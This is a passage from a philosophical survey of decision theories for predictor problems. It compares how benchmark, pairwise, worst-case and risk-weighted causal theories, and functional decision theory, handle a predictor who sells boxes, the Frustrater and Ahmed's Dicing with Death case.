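The theories diverge when an agent has three options, as the buyer does. The natural extension of Wedgwood's theory uses the average payoff of all the available options as the benchmark in each state. But Wedgwood notes that an agent always has countless terrible options, such as giving all her money to the politician she most despises. Each of them lowers the benchmark, possibly by different amounts in different states, so they can change which of the sensible options comes out best. Wedgwood therefore excludes any option that the agent is virtually certain never to choose, and any option that is dominated, meaning that another option pays at least as much in every state and more in some.

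Barnett does without a common benchmark and compares options only in pairs. Gallow shows with three boxes, P, Q and R, that this can lead to cyclic preferences. The agent must take one box. A predictor who is right 80% of the time put $50 in R if he expected her to take P, $150 in P if he expected Q, and $100 in Q if he expected R. The other boxes are empty. The measure gives

N(P, Q) = 115, N(Q, R) = 80 and N(R, P) = 15.

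She should therefore prefer P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. Gallow says Barnett recognizes that his rule has this consequence. Podgorski adds that Barnett does not try to turn the pairwise comparisons into a theory of what to do.

Gallow regards cyclic preferences as irrational and borrows a remedy from a voting method devised by Nicolaus Tideman. The agent lists her pairwise preferences from strongest to weakest. She works down the list and strikes out any preference that would complete a cycle with those she has kept. Here she strikes out the preference for R over P, which leaves P first, Q second and R last. If the three preferences were equally strong, the order of the list would be arbitrary, and the final ranking could depend on it.

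Podgorski accepts the cycles and treats a decision as a tournament. Option X defeats option Y if

V_X(X) − V_X(Y) + V_Y(X) − V_Y(Y) > 0,

which is Gallow's N(X, Y) with the terms rearranged. The theory needs a further rule for choosing winners, and Podgorski uses the "top cycle" for illustration. This is the smallest set of options whose members all defeat every option outside it, and the agent may choose any member. Among P, Q and R, each box loses to one of the others, so she may take any of the three.

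When one option defeats all the rest, the tournament has a single winner. Podgorski's example is a traveler who would rather die at home in Aleppo than in Damascus. Death predicts his choice almost perfectly. If he stays in Aleppo, he can expect 100, but would have had 1,000 in Damascus. If he goes to Damascus, he can expect 0, but would have had 1,100 in Aleppo. He misses out on less by staying (900 rather than 1,100), so Aleppo defeats Damascus.

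### The verdicts on the standard offer

As before, the buyer values a box at −$0.25 once she has decided on it, and at $1.625 once she has decided to decline. For either box,

N(box, declining) = (−$0.25 − $0) − ($0 − $1.625) = $1.375.

The two boxes tie, so Gallow ranks both above declining. Podgorski's top cycle contains only the two boxes. Barnett's preferences contain no cycle here and also favor buying. A buyer who follows any of these three rules therefore buys a box and loses 25 cents on average.

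These verdicts don't depend on how the seller's errors divide. If he is right 75% of the time, N(box, declining) is between $1 and $1.75 for any division. She still buys even if he is never wrong. In that case, she knows that any box she buys will be empty, so buying costs her $1. But she also knows that if she declined, each box would hold $3 and she would be passing up a gain of $2, so N is −$1 + $2 = $1.

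Wedgwood's average benchmark is (−$1 + $2 + $0)/3, or about 33 cents, if the seller predicted a purchase. It is ($2 + $2 + $0)/3, or about $1.33, if he predicted none. With the errors split evenly, the scores are

- buying B1: 0.75 × (−1.33) + 0.125 × 1.67 + 0.125 × 0.67 = −0.71
- declining: 0.25 × (−0.33) + 0.75 × (−1.33) = −1.08.

She buys again. Leaving out dominated options makes no difference, because none of the three is dominated.

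Wedgwood also sketches a more cautious version that allows the benchmark to be the average of any subset of the options and excludes an option only if it scores below some other on every such benchmark. All three of the buyer's options then survive. The boxes score highest when the benchmark is the average of all three options, but when it is the payoff of declining, the scores are just the conditional expectations and declining scores highest. This version therefore permits her to keep her dollar but also to lose money.

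### Ranking by the shortfall from the best

A buyer who used the best payoff in each state as her benchmark would decline. The best payoff is $2 whatever the seller predicted. If she buys, she falls $3 short of this three times in four, which gives a score of −2.25. Declining always falls $2 short, so it scores −2.00. Wedgwood considers and rejects this benchmark, which economists call "regret". Suppose each of two options would be the best if chosen, but the first would be only slightly better than its rival and the second much better. Neither involves any regret, so the rule ranks them equally, even though there is an obvious reason to prefer the second. If the benchmark were a compromise between the average and the best payoff, the buyer would decline only if it lay more than 60% of the way towards the best.

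Regret can also be measured after the decision, by comparing the causal expected utility of the chosen option with that of the best alternative. A buyer of B1 values it at −$0.25 and B2 at $1.625, so she falls short by $1.875. A decliner falls short by $1.625. Choosing the option with the smallest shortfall therefore again means declining, but only because we assumed that the seller's errors split evenly. Suppose instead that whenever he is wrong about a buyer, he predicted that she would buy the other box. B2 is then empty whenever he is wrong about a buyer of B1, so she values B2 at 0.75 × $3 − $1 = $1.25. Her shortfall drops to $1.50, which is less than the decliner's, so the rule favors buying. It does so whenever more than five-sixths of his errors about buyers name the other box, even though buying loses 25 cents on average however his errors are split.

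The pairwise rules and the regret rules give different verdicts on the standard offer because they treat the second box differently. A buyer of B1 mainly regrets not having bought B2, and a regret rule counts this against B1. A pairwise rule leaves B2 out when comparing B1 with declining, so B1 falls only 25 cents short. B1 and B2 tie when compared with each other, because a buyer of either would equally regret not having bought the other. Under a pairwise rule, her largest regret therefore never counts in favor of declining.

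### How the seller makes declining look like a mistake

In all these calculations, declining does badly because the seller fills both boxes when he expects the buyer to decline. If he left both boxes empty instead, she would have nothing to regret after declining, and she would decline under every rule above that gives her a single ranking. The pairwise rules protect her whenever declining is ratifiable. Since declining pays nothing, N(box, declining) is the value of the box once she has bought it plus its value once she has declined. When declining is ratifiable, the value once she has declined is zero or less, so the sum can be positive only if buying makes her money on average.

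So the seller has to put money in the boxes when he predicts no purchase, though again less than $3 is enough. If he puts $1.50 in each, N(box, declining) is about 6 cents, and a buyer who follows a pairwise rule still buys. He now makes about 44 cents a sale instead of 25, because he pays out less when he wrongly predicts no purchase.

The regret rules have the same weakness. Suppose the seller still puts $3 in each box when he predicts no purchase, but when he predicts that she will buy one box, he puts only $2 in the other. Buying is then less regrettable, because she misses out on less money in the box she didn't buy. The table lists the score for buying, then the score for declining, with the errors split evenly.

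| Rule | Standard offer | Boxes empty if he predicts no purchase | $2 in the other box if he predicts a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average benchmark | −0.71, −1.08: buy | −0.83, 0.42: decline | −0.54, −1.00: buy |
| Regret within each prediction | −2.25, −2.00: decline | −2.375, −0.50: decline | −1.50, −1.75: buy |
| Regret after the decision | −1.875, −1.625: decline | −1.875, 0: decline | −1.25, −1.50: buy |
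| N(box, declining) | 1.375: buy | −1.25: decline | 1.125: buy |
| Average result of buying | −$0.25 | −$0.625 | −$0.375 |

If the seller takes a dollar out of a box, the buyer who minimizes regret also buys, and his average profit rises to 37.5 cents. None of these rules guarantees that she will avoid a voluntary loss. The seller can always make declining look worse by promising more money to people he expects to decline. This costs him little, because he pays the extra money only when someone he expected to decline buys.

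Schwarz, in *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*, finds the same flaw in the psychopath case. Suppose pressing is worth −90 to a psychopath, and its value for everyone else rises from 10 to 100. Pressing now scores −45 and not pressing −50, so Wedgwood's theory recommends pressing. Schwarz does not share the intuition that pressing is clearly wrong. But anyone who has that intuition because pressing is practically suicide should not change their mind when the reward rises for non-psychopaths, since hardly any non-psychopaths press.

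The rules do better with the envelope of $40 that Spencer used against Joyce. In the version in Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory*, the predictor, called the Frustrater, puts $50 in each box if he expects the agent to take the envelope, rather than $100 in one at random. Suppose he is almost never wrong. Someone who takes the envelope gets $10 less than she would have gotten from a box, while someone who takes a box gets nothing and could have had the $40. N(envelope, box) is −10 − (−40) = 30, so under these rules she takes the envelope. But if the Frustrater put more than $80 in each box when he expected her to take the envelope, she would take a box and almost certainly find it empty.

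A defender could say that the decliner is making a mistake, because she is fairly sure that each box contains $3 and still buys neither. Causal theorists say much the same about a person who leaves $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem. The comparison is partly fair, but two-boxers actually collect the $1,000. If a buyer acts on the thought that both boxes are probably full, they probably aren't, and on these theories she knows this when she compares her options.

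### Irrelevant options

Philosophers have mostly attacked these theories on other grounds. If a theory uses an average as its benchmark, an option that nobody should take can affect which of two others it recommends, or even be recommended itself. Podgorski describes a traveler who may stay in Aleppo or go to Damascus or Babylon. Babylon is worth −1 whatever Death predicted. If Death predicted Babylon, his relatives will hand the traveler over wherever he goes, so the other cities are also worth −1. Otherwise, the payoffs for Aleppo and Damascus are as before. Babylon is never better than the other cities and is usually worse, but it is the only option that doesn't fall far below its benchmark, so Wedgwood's theory would recommend it if it weren't excluded in advance.

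Podgorski thinks the exclusion is ad hoc, since an evidentialist could also get Newcomb's problem right by excluding dominated options first. Schwarz objects that a theory of choice should explain why dominated options are bad, not merely remove them. Wedgwood answers that a dominated option is worse than its rival whatever the benchmark and whatever the probabilities, as long as none is zero, so ignoring it isn't arbitrary. But Rachael Briggs showed that the problem returns with options that are only nearly dominated. If dying in Babylon were very slightly better than dying elsewhere, the theory could no longer exclude Babylon and would recommend it.

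A seller could exploit this. Suppose he never errs. He puts 90 cents in the box he expects the buyer to take and nothing in the other, or $1.01 in each box if he expects her to decline. Declining doesn't dominate buying, because either box would earn her a cent if he predicted no purchase. If she decides on B1, she knows that she will lose 10 cents and that B2 would lose her a dollar. The average payoff of the three options is then about −37 cents, so B1 scores about +27 cents, while declining scores slightly below zero. On Wedgwood's theory with the average benchmark, she pays a dollar for a box that she knows will contain 90 cents, because the empty box lowers the benchmark. Under the pairwise rules she declines, since N(box, declining) is −$0.10 + $0.01, which is negative.

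Schwarz describes a related case in which the theory rejects the only ratifiable option. An agent can press a red button, a green button or neither, and is confident that her twin is making the same choice.

| | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Green | $5 | $5 | −$40 |
| Neither | $0 | $10 | $0 |

She can expect $10 from red and would not want to change her mind after choosing it. But the −$40 in the last column lowers that benchmark to −$10, so pressing neither scores +10 against +5 for red. Gallow's method ranks red first. Podgorski's top cycle permits all three options, because red defeats pressing neither, pressing neither defeats green, and green ties with red. Podgorski concedes that most people who study tournaments think the top cycle lets in too many winners, and mentions stricter rules that could replace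 it.

Wedgwood's reply to the general complaint is that an agent with three options is in a different situation from an agent with only two of them, so she may reasonably rank those two differently. On his theory, an option's ranking depends on how it compares with everything else she could do. Schwarz agrees that extra options may sometimes matter, but thinks that in these cases they clearly shouldn't. Wedgwood is also unmoved by Briggs's proof that no theory satisfies both a Pareto principle and self-sovereignty. The proof treats each option as a voter with opinions about all the options, and he sees no reason to count those votes. On his theory, the only thing that matters about an option is how well it does given that the agent chooses it.

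The tournament avoids the worst of these results. Podgorski shows that under the top cycle, adding an impermissible option never changes which of the others are permissible, and a dominated option is never the only permissible one. But a dominated option can still be permissible. Suppose a perfect predictor has filled three crates. If he predicted A, then A holds $1,000, B holds $1,001 and C is empty. If he predicted B, C holds $1 and the others are empty. If he predicted C, all three are empty. B defeats A, C defeats B and A defeats C, so the agent may take any of them, including A, although B is never worse than A and she would have to take B if C weren't there. Podgorski finds this tolerable, and better than requiring her to take C, the only ratifiable crate, which is certain to be empty if she takes it.

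### Why the evidentialist's figures keep returning

Podgorski also proves that a scoring rule of this kind can't exclude the influence of irrelevant options and still take instability into account. Suppose a rule gives each option an overall value, and its comparison of A and B depends only on V_A(A), V_A(B), V_B(A) and V_B(B), never on a third option. Then the comparison can depend only on V_A(A) and V_B(B), the conditional expectations of A and B.

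The proof adds a third option, C, such that V_A(A), V_A(C), V_C(A) and V_C(C) are all equal. A and C must then have the same overall value, so B compares with A exactly as it compares with C. But V_B(A) can differ from V_B(C), and V_A(B) from V_C(B), by any amount, so these figures cannot affect the comparison. The only sensible rule left is to choose the option with the highest conditional expectation, as EDT does, which means taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The theorem does not apply to the tournament, because the tournament never gives an option an overall value.

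The buyer could protect herself from the seller without going as far as EDT, by rejecting any option whose conditional expectation is lower than the amount that some other option pays for certain. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem could accept this restriction, because taking only one box does not guarantee her any money. The restriction would also never rule out an option that dominates the safe one, since such an option pays at least the safe amount in every state. But it would let evidential expectations override causal ones, and the buyer would have to decline while thinking that each box was worth $1.625 to her.

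## Declining out of caution

A causal theorist who compares an option's expected payoff, conditional on her choosing it, with another option's guaranteed payoff is using the evidentialist's figures. A cautious buyer might decline the seller's offer without using those figures. She could admit that she doesn't know what the seller predicted and assume the worst, or she could give bad outcomes more weight than good ones. Either way, she would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

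### Rating each box by its worst case

The proof that CDT recommends buying assumes that the buyer has one definite credence in each prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest replacing this assumption with a set of credence functions, each giving definite credences to the three predictions. The buyer would rate each option by its lowest causal expected utility across the set and choose the option with the highest rating. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out this worst-case rule in 1989.

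Buying B1 has an expected value of $2 − $3q1 on a credence function that assigns q1 to the seller having predicted B1. Suppose one function in the buyer's set assigns 0.99 to his having predicted B1, and another assigns 0.99 to his having predicted B2. Each box then has a worst-case expected value of −$0.97. Declining is worth $0 on every function, so she declines.

On each function, some box is still worth at least 50 cents, but it isn't always the same box. Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, shows why this matters with an example. One option pays $10 for certain, a second pays $11 in one state and nothing in the other, and a third does the reverse. In each state, one of the other options pays more than the first, but a person who doesn't know the state can sensibly take the $10. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more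 than taking one on every function, so its worst case is $1,000 better too.

Having a set of credence functions does not by itself protect the buyer. Isaac Levi's rule for such sets permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one function in the set. Declining never has the highest expected utility, so Levi's rule still requires her to buy a box.

The buyer also doesn't need to consider near-certainty about the prediction, which would be hard to justify when the seller is right only 75% of the time. Her credence that he predicted B1 ranges from 0.125, if she is certain that she won't buy B1, to 0.75, if she is certain that she will. The worst case for B1 in this range is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, and she still declines.

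This is also B1's conditional expectation. If a probability function makes her certain of taking an option, the option's causal expected utility on that function equals its conditional expectation. So if her set contains such a function for every option, the worst-case rule never rates an option above its conditional expectation, and she will never take an option that pays less on average than she could have had for certain. The rule therefore gives her the protection she hoped to get by using the evidentialist's figures, whatever the seller puts in the boxes.

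The protection weakens if she knows more about herself. She declines only if her set includes a credence above 2/3 that he predicted B1 and a credence above 2/3 that he predicted B2. For each box, this requires a credence above about 0.87 that she will buy it. If her highest credence that she will buy each box is 0.8, the worst-case expected gain from each is 12.5 cents, and she buys one. If it is 0.9, she refuses the standard offer, but the seller can get her to buy by raising the prize from $3 to $3.50. Her worst-case expected gain from each box is then 0.3125 × $3.50 − $1, or about 9 cents, and he still makes 12.5 cents per sale on average.

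If the buyer has a coin whose outcome the seller can't foresee, the rule tells her to toss it, since a toss is worth at least 50 cents on every function. An ordinary causal theorist never strictly prefers tossing to buying the better-looking box. To explain why a worst-case agent may want to randomize, Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, interpret the rule as a game against a bookie who picks a function from the agent's set. They prove that her best worst-case choice is an equilibrium strategy in this game. Most people, they add, don't really face a bookie who wants them to suffer, but the buyer nearly does.

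### Whether she has reason to be unsure

A set of credence functions would be a poor defense if the buyer adopted it only to avoid this seller. Borchert argues that some evidence is too unspecific to justify any precise credence. Elga (2010) gives an example in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, although he rejects this conclusion. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say how confident you should be that the next object will be toothpaste, and being better at calculating wouldn't help.

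An example Borchert takes from Scott Sturgeon is closer to the buyer's position. A box contains three blue balls, one of which has a red spot, and an unknown number of balls in other colors. If you draw a ball, your credence that it has a red spot given that it is blue should be 1/3, but you have no basis for an overall credence that it has one. Similarly, the buyer can tell from the seller's record how likely each prediction is given each choice she might make, but not how likely it is overall. Borchert thinks that precise credences in the predictions would therefore be irrational, and that CDT cannot be blamed for what happens to people who have them.

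The obvious objection is that she can calculate the missing credences from her credences about her own choice. If she knows that she follows the worst-case rule, she can expect to decline. Every function in her set should then give a credence of 0.125 to each of the predictions B1 and B2. That makes each box worth $1.625, so the rule requires her to buy, and declining is as unstable as it was under ordinary CDT.

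Borchert replies that it is a fallacy to reason from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this" or "I shouldn't", and that an agent should assess her options without relying on such forecasts. Joyce agrees about the fallacy but thinks that an agent may use a forecast of her act as evidence about what the boxes contain. Borchert sees this as the same fallacy with an extra step, but concedes that the argument is not decisive. Joyce's position seems stronger. The buyer's forecast is evidence about the boxes, and Joyce's principle of Full Information requires her to use freely available evidence of that kind. A buyer who accepts the principle cannot rely on the worst-case rule to keep her from buying.

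### Refusing two bets that guarantee a profit

Elga argues that nobody can act rationally on imprecise credences. Suppose an agent knows in advance that she will be offered two bets in quick succession. Bet A loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whatever the weather. But if the agent's credence in rain ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, the lowest expected value is −$5 for Bet A and −$7.50 for Bet B. If she judges each bet separately by its lowest expected value, she refuses both and gives up a certain $5, which Elga thinks no perfectly rational agent would do.

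Elga originally counted the worst-case rule among those that allow an agent to refuse both bets, but he withdrew that claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). An agent who looks ahead sees that if she accepts Bet A, she will later accept Bet B, because the pair guarantees $5 and Bet A alone might lose $10. If she refuses Bet A, she will also refuse Bet B and gain nothing. The rule therefore requires her to accept Bet A. Elga's argument still applies to more permissive rules such as Levi's, but those rules don't let the buyer decline.

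Bradley (2012), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*, defends an agent who refuses both sides of a single bet. An urn holds 100 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are yellow or blue in an unknown proportion. Someone who won't bet on yellow needn't be willing to bet against it at the same odds, because she may be reluctant only because she has little evidence, not because she has evidence against yellow. If tickets that pay £1 cost 10p for yellow, 10p for blue and 30p for red, she may refuse the yellow and blue tickets separately but still buy all three together for a certain profit of 50p. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also answer Elga by arguing that agents with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also rejects Elga's conclusion.

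As with Elga's bets, at least one of the seller's boxes always pays. Together they cost $2 and hold at least $3. A worst-case buyer would take both, but the seller lets her take only one, so she isn't refusing a guaranteed profit when she declines. Her willingness to turn down each box separately protects her. A buyer with a single credence function always accepts one of the two, and the seller profits from this.

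The worst-case rule can also cost her money in a different way, because it sometimes makes an agent pay to avoid information. Grünwald and Halpern describe an agent who must guess a hidden digit, which is 1 with probability 2/3 and otherwise 0. If a correct guess wins $1, she guesses 1 and expects about 67 cents. But suppose she first sees a second digit and has no idea how it is related to the hidden one. Whatever the second digit is, the probability that the hidden digit is 1 could now be anything. Under the worst-case rule, she then guesses at random and expects 50 cents.

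If she foresees this, she will pay up to about 17 cents not to see the second digit. Someone could charge her 10 cents to keep it covered, even though she could have looked for free and still guessed 1. This is a voluntary loss, much like the 20 cents that a causal theorist pays on Monday to avoid Tuesday's offer.

Grünwald and Halpern think such an agent has confused two games. If the bookie must choose his function before the second digit appears, her original plan is still best after she sees the digit, and she should carry it out. If he may choose afterwards, the information helps him too, and she is right to fear it. They also prove that the conflict cannot arise if her set contains every combination of its credences about what she will observe with its credences given each observation. A worst-case buyer without such a set can therefore still lose money unless she keeps to her original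 plans.

### Risk aversion and the Frustrater

The second kind of caution needs only one credence function. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, an agent starts with the utility of an option's worst outcome. She then adds each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by r(p), where p is her probability of doing at least that well and the function r represents her attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of its value.

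The theory is motivated by common preferences that don't involve predictors. Many people prefer a guaranteed prize of 1 unit of utility to a lottery with an 89% chance of 1, a 10% chance of 2 and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of 2 to an 11% chance of 1. Whatever utilities we assign to the prizes, these preferences can't both maximize expected utility, but the theory allows both if r(p) = p².

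Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, applies the theory to the case of the Frustrater and the $40 envelope, which comes from Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*. The payoffs are as follows:

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

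The causal expected utilities of the two boxes always add up to $100, so at least one of them is $50 or more and CDT never recommends the envelope. Spencer and Wells think the agent should take it, although they also favor taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If her credence is 0.25 for each box being predicted and 0.5 for the envelope, and r(p) = p², each box is worth 0.75² × $50 + 0.25² × $50 = $31.25, so she takes the envelope.

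If she were sure that the Frustrater had predicted the envelope, she would value each box at $50 and prefer either box to the envelope. Solomon therefore lets her deliberate to equilibrium. If the Frustrater is right 90% of the time and his errors split evenly, she ends up indifferent among the three options, with a credence of about 0.85 that she will take the envelope.

The same risk function helps the buyer much less in the standard offer. A box is worth −$1 + $3 × r(p) to her, where p is her credence that it is full.

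| Credences that he predicted B1, B2 and no purchase | Better box if r(p) = p | Better box if r(p) = p² | Risk-averse choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | $0.65 | −$0.09 | Decline |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | $1.00 | $0.33 | Buy |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | $1.70 | $1.43 | Buy |

The cautious buyer declines only if each box seems less than about 58% likely to be full. As she becomes more confident that she will decline, both boxes seem more likely to be full, and buying becomes attractive again. At equilibrium, her credence that she will decline is about 0.05. If she acts with probabilities that match her credences, she buys about 95% of the time and loses an average of about 24 cents per offer, almost as much as a risk-neutral buyer.

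Declining becomes ratifiable only if she is extremely risk-averse. With r(p) = p⁹, a buyer who has decided to decline values each box at about −$0.10, so she keeps her dollar. But the same risk aversion would make her refuse to pay more than 20 cents for an even chance of $100, and turn down many other good bets.

The seller can also make the offer more attractive. If he cuts the price to 90 cents, a buyer with r(p) = p² always values the better box at least about 5 cents above its price, so she buys, and he makes 15 cents per sale. If he keeps the price at $1 and raises the prize to $3.50, she values the better box at least 11 cents above its price, and he makes 12.5 cents per sale.

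Borchert and Spencer, in *Newcomb, Frustrated*, double the money in the Frustrater's boxes and leave $40 in the envelope. With r(p) = p², the better box is then always worth at least $50, so the agent takes a box. They argue that doubling the money shouldn't change what is rational, because anyone who takes a box is still almost certain to find it empty. If that is right, risk aversion can't fully explain why the envelope seems the better choice.

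Their main case adds a fourth option to this doubled version, paying $20 for the envelope. If a second predictor expected the agent to pay, he has put an extra $40 in the envelope and in each box. Paying resembles taking one box in Newcomb's problem, since it is good news but always leaves her $20 worse off than taking the envelope for free. Borchert and Spencer argue that anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the envelope in the Frustrater should take the free envelope here. On Gallow's theory she should take a box, and on Spencer's she should pay. The worst-case rule gives Borchert and Spencer's verdict if her set includes near-certainty of each prediction, because the worst case is then about $40 for the free envelope, about $20 for paying, and close to $0 for each box.

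Solomon concedes that risk aversion doesn't help in Ahmed's case of a coin that Death cannot predict, since tossing it looks as risky as going straight to either city. He takes this as a sign that the explanation doesn't cover too much. He stays neutral on whether risk aversion is rational. A causal theorist who thinks it irrational can say that people who prefer the envelope are making a familiar mistake about risk. That reply won't work for the standard offer, because Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate a risk-neutral buyer, whose reason not to buy is that she would lose 25 cents on average. Buchak's theory permits but does not require caution, so a risk-neutral buyer who follows its causal version still buys a box.

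## Whether an unpredictable coin is worth paying for

A coin whose outcome the seller cannot foresee would let the buyer make money from the standard offer, at least if the coin is free. In *Dicing with Death* (2014), Arif Ahmed argues that a causal decision theorist would refuse to pay for such a coin, and that her refusal refutes CDT. In his example, as in Death in Damascus, a traveler learns that Death has predicted which city she will be in tomorrow. For a small fee, a merchant will toss a fair coin that sends her to Aleppo on heads and keeps her in Damascus on tails. Death can foresee whether she will buy the toss, but not how the coin will land.

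Ahmed compares the case to hide-and-seek. It is better to play against someone who can't predict where you will hide than against someone who can, and a theory is false if it denies this.

### Why CDT refuses the coin

Suppose survival is worth 10 to the traveler, death is worth 0, and the fee is d. Let p be her credence that Death will be in Damascus.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Causal expected utility |
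|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 10 | 10p |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 0 | 10 − 10p |
| Toss the coin | 5 − d | 5 − d | 5 − d |

The last row averages over heads and tails. The figures for the two cities add up to 10, so at least one city is always worth 5 or more, and the toss is worth less than that city by at least the fee. If she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, she already has an even chance of surviving wherever she goes, so she sees no point in paying for a coin that gives her the same chance.

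An evidentialist is willing to pay for the coin. If Death never errs about people who choose a city for themselves, each city has a conditional expectation of 0, and she will pay any fee below 5. If he is right 90% of the time, each city has a conditional expectation of 1, and she will pay up to 4. Even if he is right only 60% of the time, she will pay up to 1.

Further deliberation doesn't change CDT's verdict. In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu (2018) defends CDT but accepts Ahmed's calculation. Lu shows that the traveler's deliberation has only one equilibrium. Because of the fee, at least one city always looks better to her than tossing, so at equilibrium she is certain that she won't toss and has a credence of 1/2 in choosing each city. Joyce would then let her pick either city but not buy the coin.

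### What Death can foresee

Once the traveler is evenly torn, something other than her reasons has to break the tie. Schwarz's reply to Ahmed, *Dicing with death*, distinguishes four cases, according to whether Death can foresee the tie-break, the coin, both or neither. In the table, Death is always right about what he can foresee and right half the time about what he can't.

| What Death can foresee | CDT's apparent advice | Average result | EDT's advice | Average result |
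|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Stay undecided | 5 | Toss | 5 − d |
| Only the coin | Stay undecided | 5 | Go to either city | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | Stay undecided | 0 | Toss | 5 − d |
| Both | Stay undecided | 0 | Go to either city | 0 |

If Death can foresee neither the coin toss nor how an undecided traveler will break the tie, she has the same even chance as one who tosses the coin, and she saves the fee. If he can foresee only the coin toss, the coin is useless, and an evidentialist who decides on a city will meet him there. Schwarz counts both cases as counterexamples to EDT. EDT does better only when Death can foresee the tie-break but not the coin toss, which is the case Ahmed has in mind.

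An evidentialist could dispute the first two rows. Schwarz himself thinks that an agent's options include states of indecision. If they do, staying undecided has a conditional expectation of 5 in both rows, higher than any other option's, so EDT recommends it too. A causal theorist might reply that an evidentialist has no way to stay undecided. The traveler who follows CDT stays torn because leaning towards one city makes the other look better, which doesn't happen to an evidentialist. But an evidentialist who values indecision at 5 and each city at 0 has a reason not to settle on a city.

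In any case, Ahmed needs only one case in which CDT gives bad advice, so it doesn't matter how many of the four favor each theory. It matters more how much better Death is at foreseeing tie-breaks than at foreseeing coins. Let r be the probability that he foresees which city a torn traveler will pick, and s the probability that he foresees where the coin will send her. Picking is worth 10(1 − r) on average, and tossing is worth 10(1 − s) − d. She therefore does better by tossing whenever

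r − s > d/10.

When the fee is 0.5 and the seller can only guess how the coin will land, she does better by tossing it if he foresees more than 55% of tie-breaks. CDT's comparison of the coin with the cities does not depend on r, the share of tie-breaks he foresees, so its recommendation is the same whether he foresees half of them or all of them.

### Why tossing is unstable too

Schwarz doubts that CDT recommends indecision when Death can foresee only the tie-break. For a traveler in each state of mind, the next table gives the causal expected utility of each act and the average result she should expect if she acts from that state.

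| State of mind | Aleppo | Damascus | Toss | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided on Aleppo | 0 | 10 | 5 − d | 0 |
| Decided on Damascus | 10 | 0 | 5 − d | 0 |
| Evenly torn | 5 | 5 | 5 − d | 0 |
| Decided to toss | 5 | 5 | 5 − d | 5 − d |

A torn traveler expects to meet Death, so she would rather go firmly to either city, or buy the coin if it costs less than 5. If she decides to toss, she thinks Death foresaw this and had to guess how the coin would land, so he is equally likely to be in either city. She could then save the fee by going straight to Aleppo, with the same even chance of surviving. But once she decides to do that, she should expect Death to be there. None of the four states is stable, so on Schwarz's view CDT recommends neither buying the coin nor doing without it.

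This answers the charge that CDT sends the traveler to her death, but CDT still doesn't advise her to take the available even chance of surviving. Schwarz admits that this result is a little awkward but finds it intuitive, especially if she would lose her arms by tossing the coin.

A traveler who has decided to toss would gain only d by changing her mind, while one who has decided on a city would gain 10. Theories that rank unstable options therefore favor the coin if the fee is low enough, but the maximum fee differs between them. Under the pairwise rule that Gallow and Podgorski use, N(toss, Aleppo) is −d + (5 − d), or 5 − 2d, so she pays up to 2.5. With Wedgwood's average benchmark she pays up to 5, the same as an evidentialist facing a perfect predictor. If she minimizes her regret after the decision, she pays up to 10, which can't be right because she would be paying nearly the full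 value of survival for an even chance of it.

### Levinstein and Soares's diagnosis

Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, use Ahmed's case to argue against Joyce's and Arntzenius's versions of CDT. Their traveler values her life at $1,000 and can buy the coin for $1. Buying the coin is worth $499 to her, and at least one city is always worth $500 or more, so she doesn't buy it. They find it hard to believe that even a committed causal theorist would turn it down.

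Randomizing in her head, which a causal theorist might suggest as a free alternative, doesn't protect the traveler if Death can predict the result. Levinstein and Soares allow her a mental coin with any bias she likes, but they stipulate that it is only pseudo-random. Death can predict every toss, even though she can't detect any pattern beyond how often it lands heads. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Death likewise finds an agent who uses pseudo-randomness to reach the equilibrium that Arntzenius describes, even though the agent is uncertain what he will do.

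Levinstein and Soares think CDT goes wrong because it recognizes only causal dependence. Buying the coin has no effect on where Death is, so it looks like a wasted dollar to a causal theorist. But Death chose his city by working out how the traveler makes decisions. If she had chosen Aleppo without the coin, he would have chosen Aleppo too.

Their alternative is functional decision theory (FDT), under which the agent considers what would happen if her decision procedure gave a different answer and accurate predictions changed to match. If it told her to go to Aleppo or stay in Damascus, Death would be in the city it chose. If it told her to buy the coin, Death would predict the purchase but could only guess where the coin would send her. Choosing either city directly is therefore worth $0 and buying the coin is worth $499, so she buys it.

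An evidentialist gets the same three figures, so the coin alone gives no reason to prefer FDT to EDT. Levinstein and Soares separate the two with a case of blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumor is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 in just two cases, when there are no termites and she will pay on receiving it, and when there are termites and she won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying would be strong evidence that the house has no termites, so under EDT she should pay. Under FDT and CDT she shouldn't, because the termites don't depend on her decision procedure or on her act.

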